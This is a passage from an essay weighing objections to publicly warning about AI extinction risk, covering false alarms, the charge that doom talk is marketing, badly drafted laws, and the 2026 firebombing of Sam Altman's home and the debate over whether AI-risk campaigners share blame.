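Jacob Coxon wrote in September that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, many people will remember this as a false prediction, although he said only that it could happen. Ball noted that similar warnings go back at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Officials who have heard several such warnings may stop listening to them, and perhaps to warnings about other dangers too.

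Even an accurate forecaster can appear to have been wrong. If someone correctly puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% over a decade, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time. A warning that leads to successful prevention also looks like a false alarm afterwards.

In 1976 the US government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, hundreds of vaccinated people developed a rare form of paralysis, and the programme became a standard example of official overreaction. Astronomers handled the asteroid scare of early 2025 better. They published the odds of an impact, explained that further observations would change them, and lowered them from about 3% to almost nothing within weeks. The driver can copy them by giving odds instead of dates and saying what would change her mind.

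If a visitor gives a staffer a false statistic in a briefing and the staffer repeats it to a senator, the staffer looks foolish and is unlikely to invite the visitor back. A constituent who makes this mistake probably loses access to only one office, but a professional who repeats it in a hundred offices could lose access to many. García Martínez's method of handing over other people's statements reduces this risk, as does admitting ignorance when a staffer asks a hard question.

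### Advertising the danger

Another objection, made in an Undark essay, is that "doomsaying is great marketing." Warning people that AI could end humanity also suggests that it is extraordinarily powerful, which helps the companies selling it. The Nation argued that such talk also lets established companies shape the rules in their favour.

AI-related shares fell in September after company heads called for a slowdown, which is evidence against the idea that warnings attract investors. The idea is more worrying when applied to governments and armed groups. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American programme that built one. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in the group that became al-Qaeda's core, wrote in a memo that he and his associates had noticed biological weapons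 only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

The Politico poll suggests how this might work with AI. A voter or senator who hears mainly that superintelligence would be the most powerful technology ever built may conclude that America must build it before China does. The driver would do better to stress that nobody, including the country that built it first, would know how to control it. She would add very little to the hype anyway, since the companies describe their products' power to far more people than she could.

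### Getting the wrong law

Politicians under pressure sometimes pass the first bill available. In 1991, after a series of dog attacks, the British Parliament rushed through a law banning several types, including "the type known as the pit bull terrier". Courts then had to work out which dogs belonged to that type. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence, which might cover products already on sale, could cause similar trouble on a larger scale.

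A well-drafted law can also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. The Senate draft that Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated would have overridden state AI laws, so public pressure to pass something could have left some states with weaker protection than before. Strict licensing might also protect large companies from smaller competitors, as The Nation has complained.

Ministers cited Just Stop Oil's protests to justify tougher laws against protest. Berglund and colleagues found that the public had favoured such laws before the group appeared, so ministers might have passed them anyway.

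This is a reason to ask for something specific. A letter that says "do something about AI" leaves the choice of policy to whoever drafts the bill, possibly with a company lobbyist's help. If the driver asks for independent testing before release, with no override of state laws, her representative at least knows which compromises would disappoint her.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man, who they said then went to the company's headquarters and tried to set fire to it. Nobody was hurt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

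The suspect had joined PauseAI's public online forum about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had never held a role in the group or attended its events. He had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the head of the Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack.

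Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, interviewed people who disagreed about how much responsibility campaigners bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, said that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She also cited an incident in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to stay inside its offices after callers reported that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to kill people. Stop AI says it removed him from the group that year. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring their concerns could itself cause resentment.

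PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. That is plausible but, like Weiss-Blatt's claim, it rests on very few cases. Things other than talk of extinction can also precede violence. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported that a few days before the attack, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre.

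A speaker can lower the risk without hiding the danger. The driver can criticise what companies do without calling their staff murderers, tell a frightened listener that extinction is not certain, and suggest something lawful to do that evening. If someone talks about violence, she should object and, if the threat seems serious, tell the police.

### Which objections are reasons to keep quiet?

Most of these objections apply only to certain ways of speaking up. Someone can warn about a risk without blocking a road, recruiting politicians from a single party, naming a date for the end of the world or demanding a vague law.

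Three of these harms apply even to a careful speaker. A hearing on extinction takes up time a committee could have spent on something else, people learn from any honest description of a dangerous technology that it is powerful, and a warning may reach someone unstable. These are weak reasons for the driver to keep quiet about AI, because company heads and senators have already put the danger on the front pages. Her silence would prevent almost none of the harm, and she might still be one of the few people who write to ask for a particular test.

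Speaking publicly about a danger is riskier when hardly anyone has noticed it. If a biologist finds an easy way to make a virus more lethal, a public description could give someone the idea, however carefully it is worded. The biologist should take the details privately to officials who can act on them, and tell the public only that laboratories need stricter rules.
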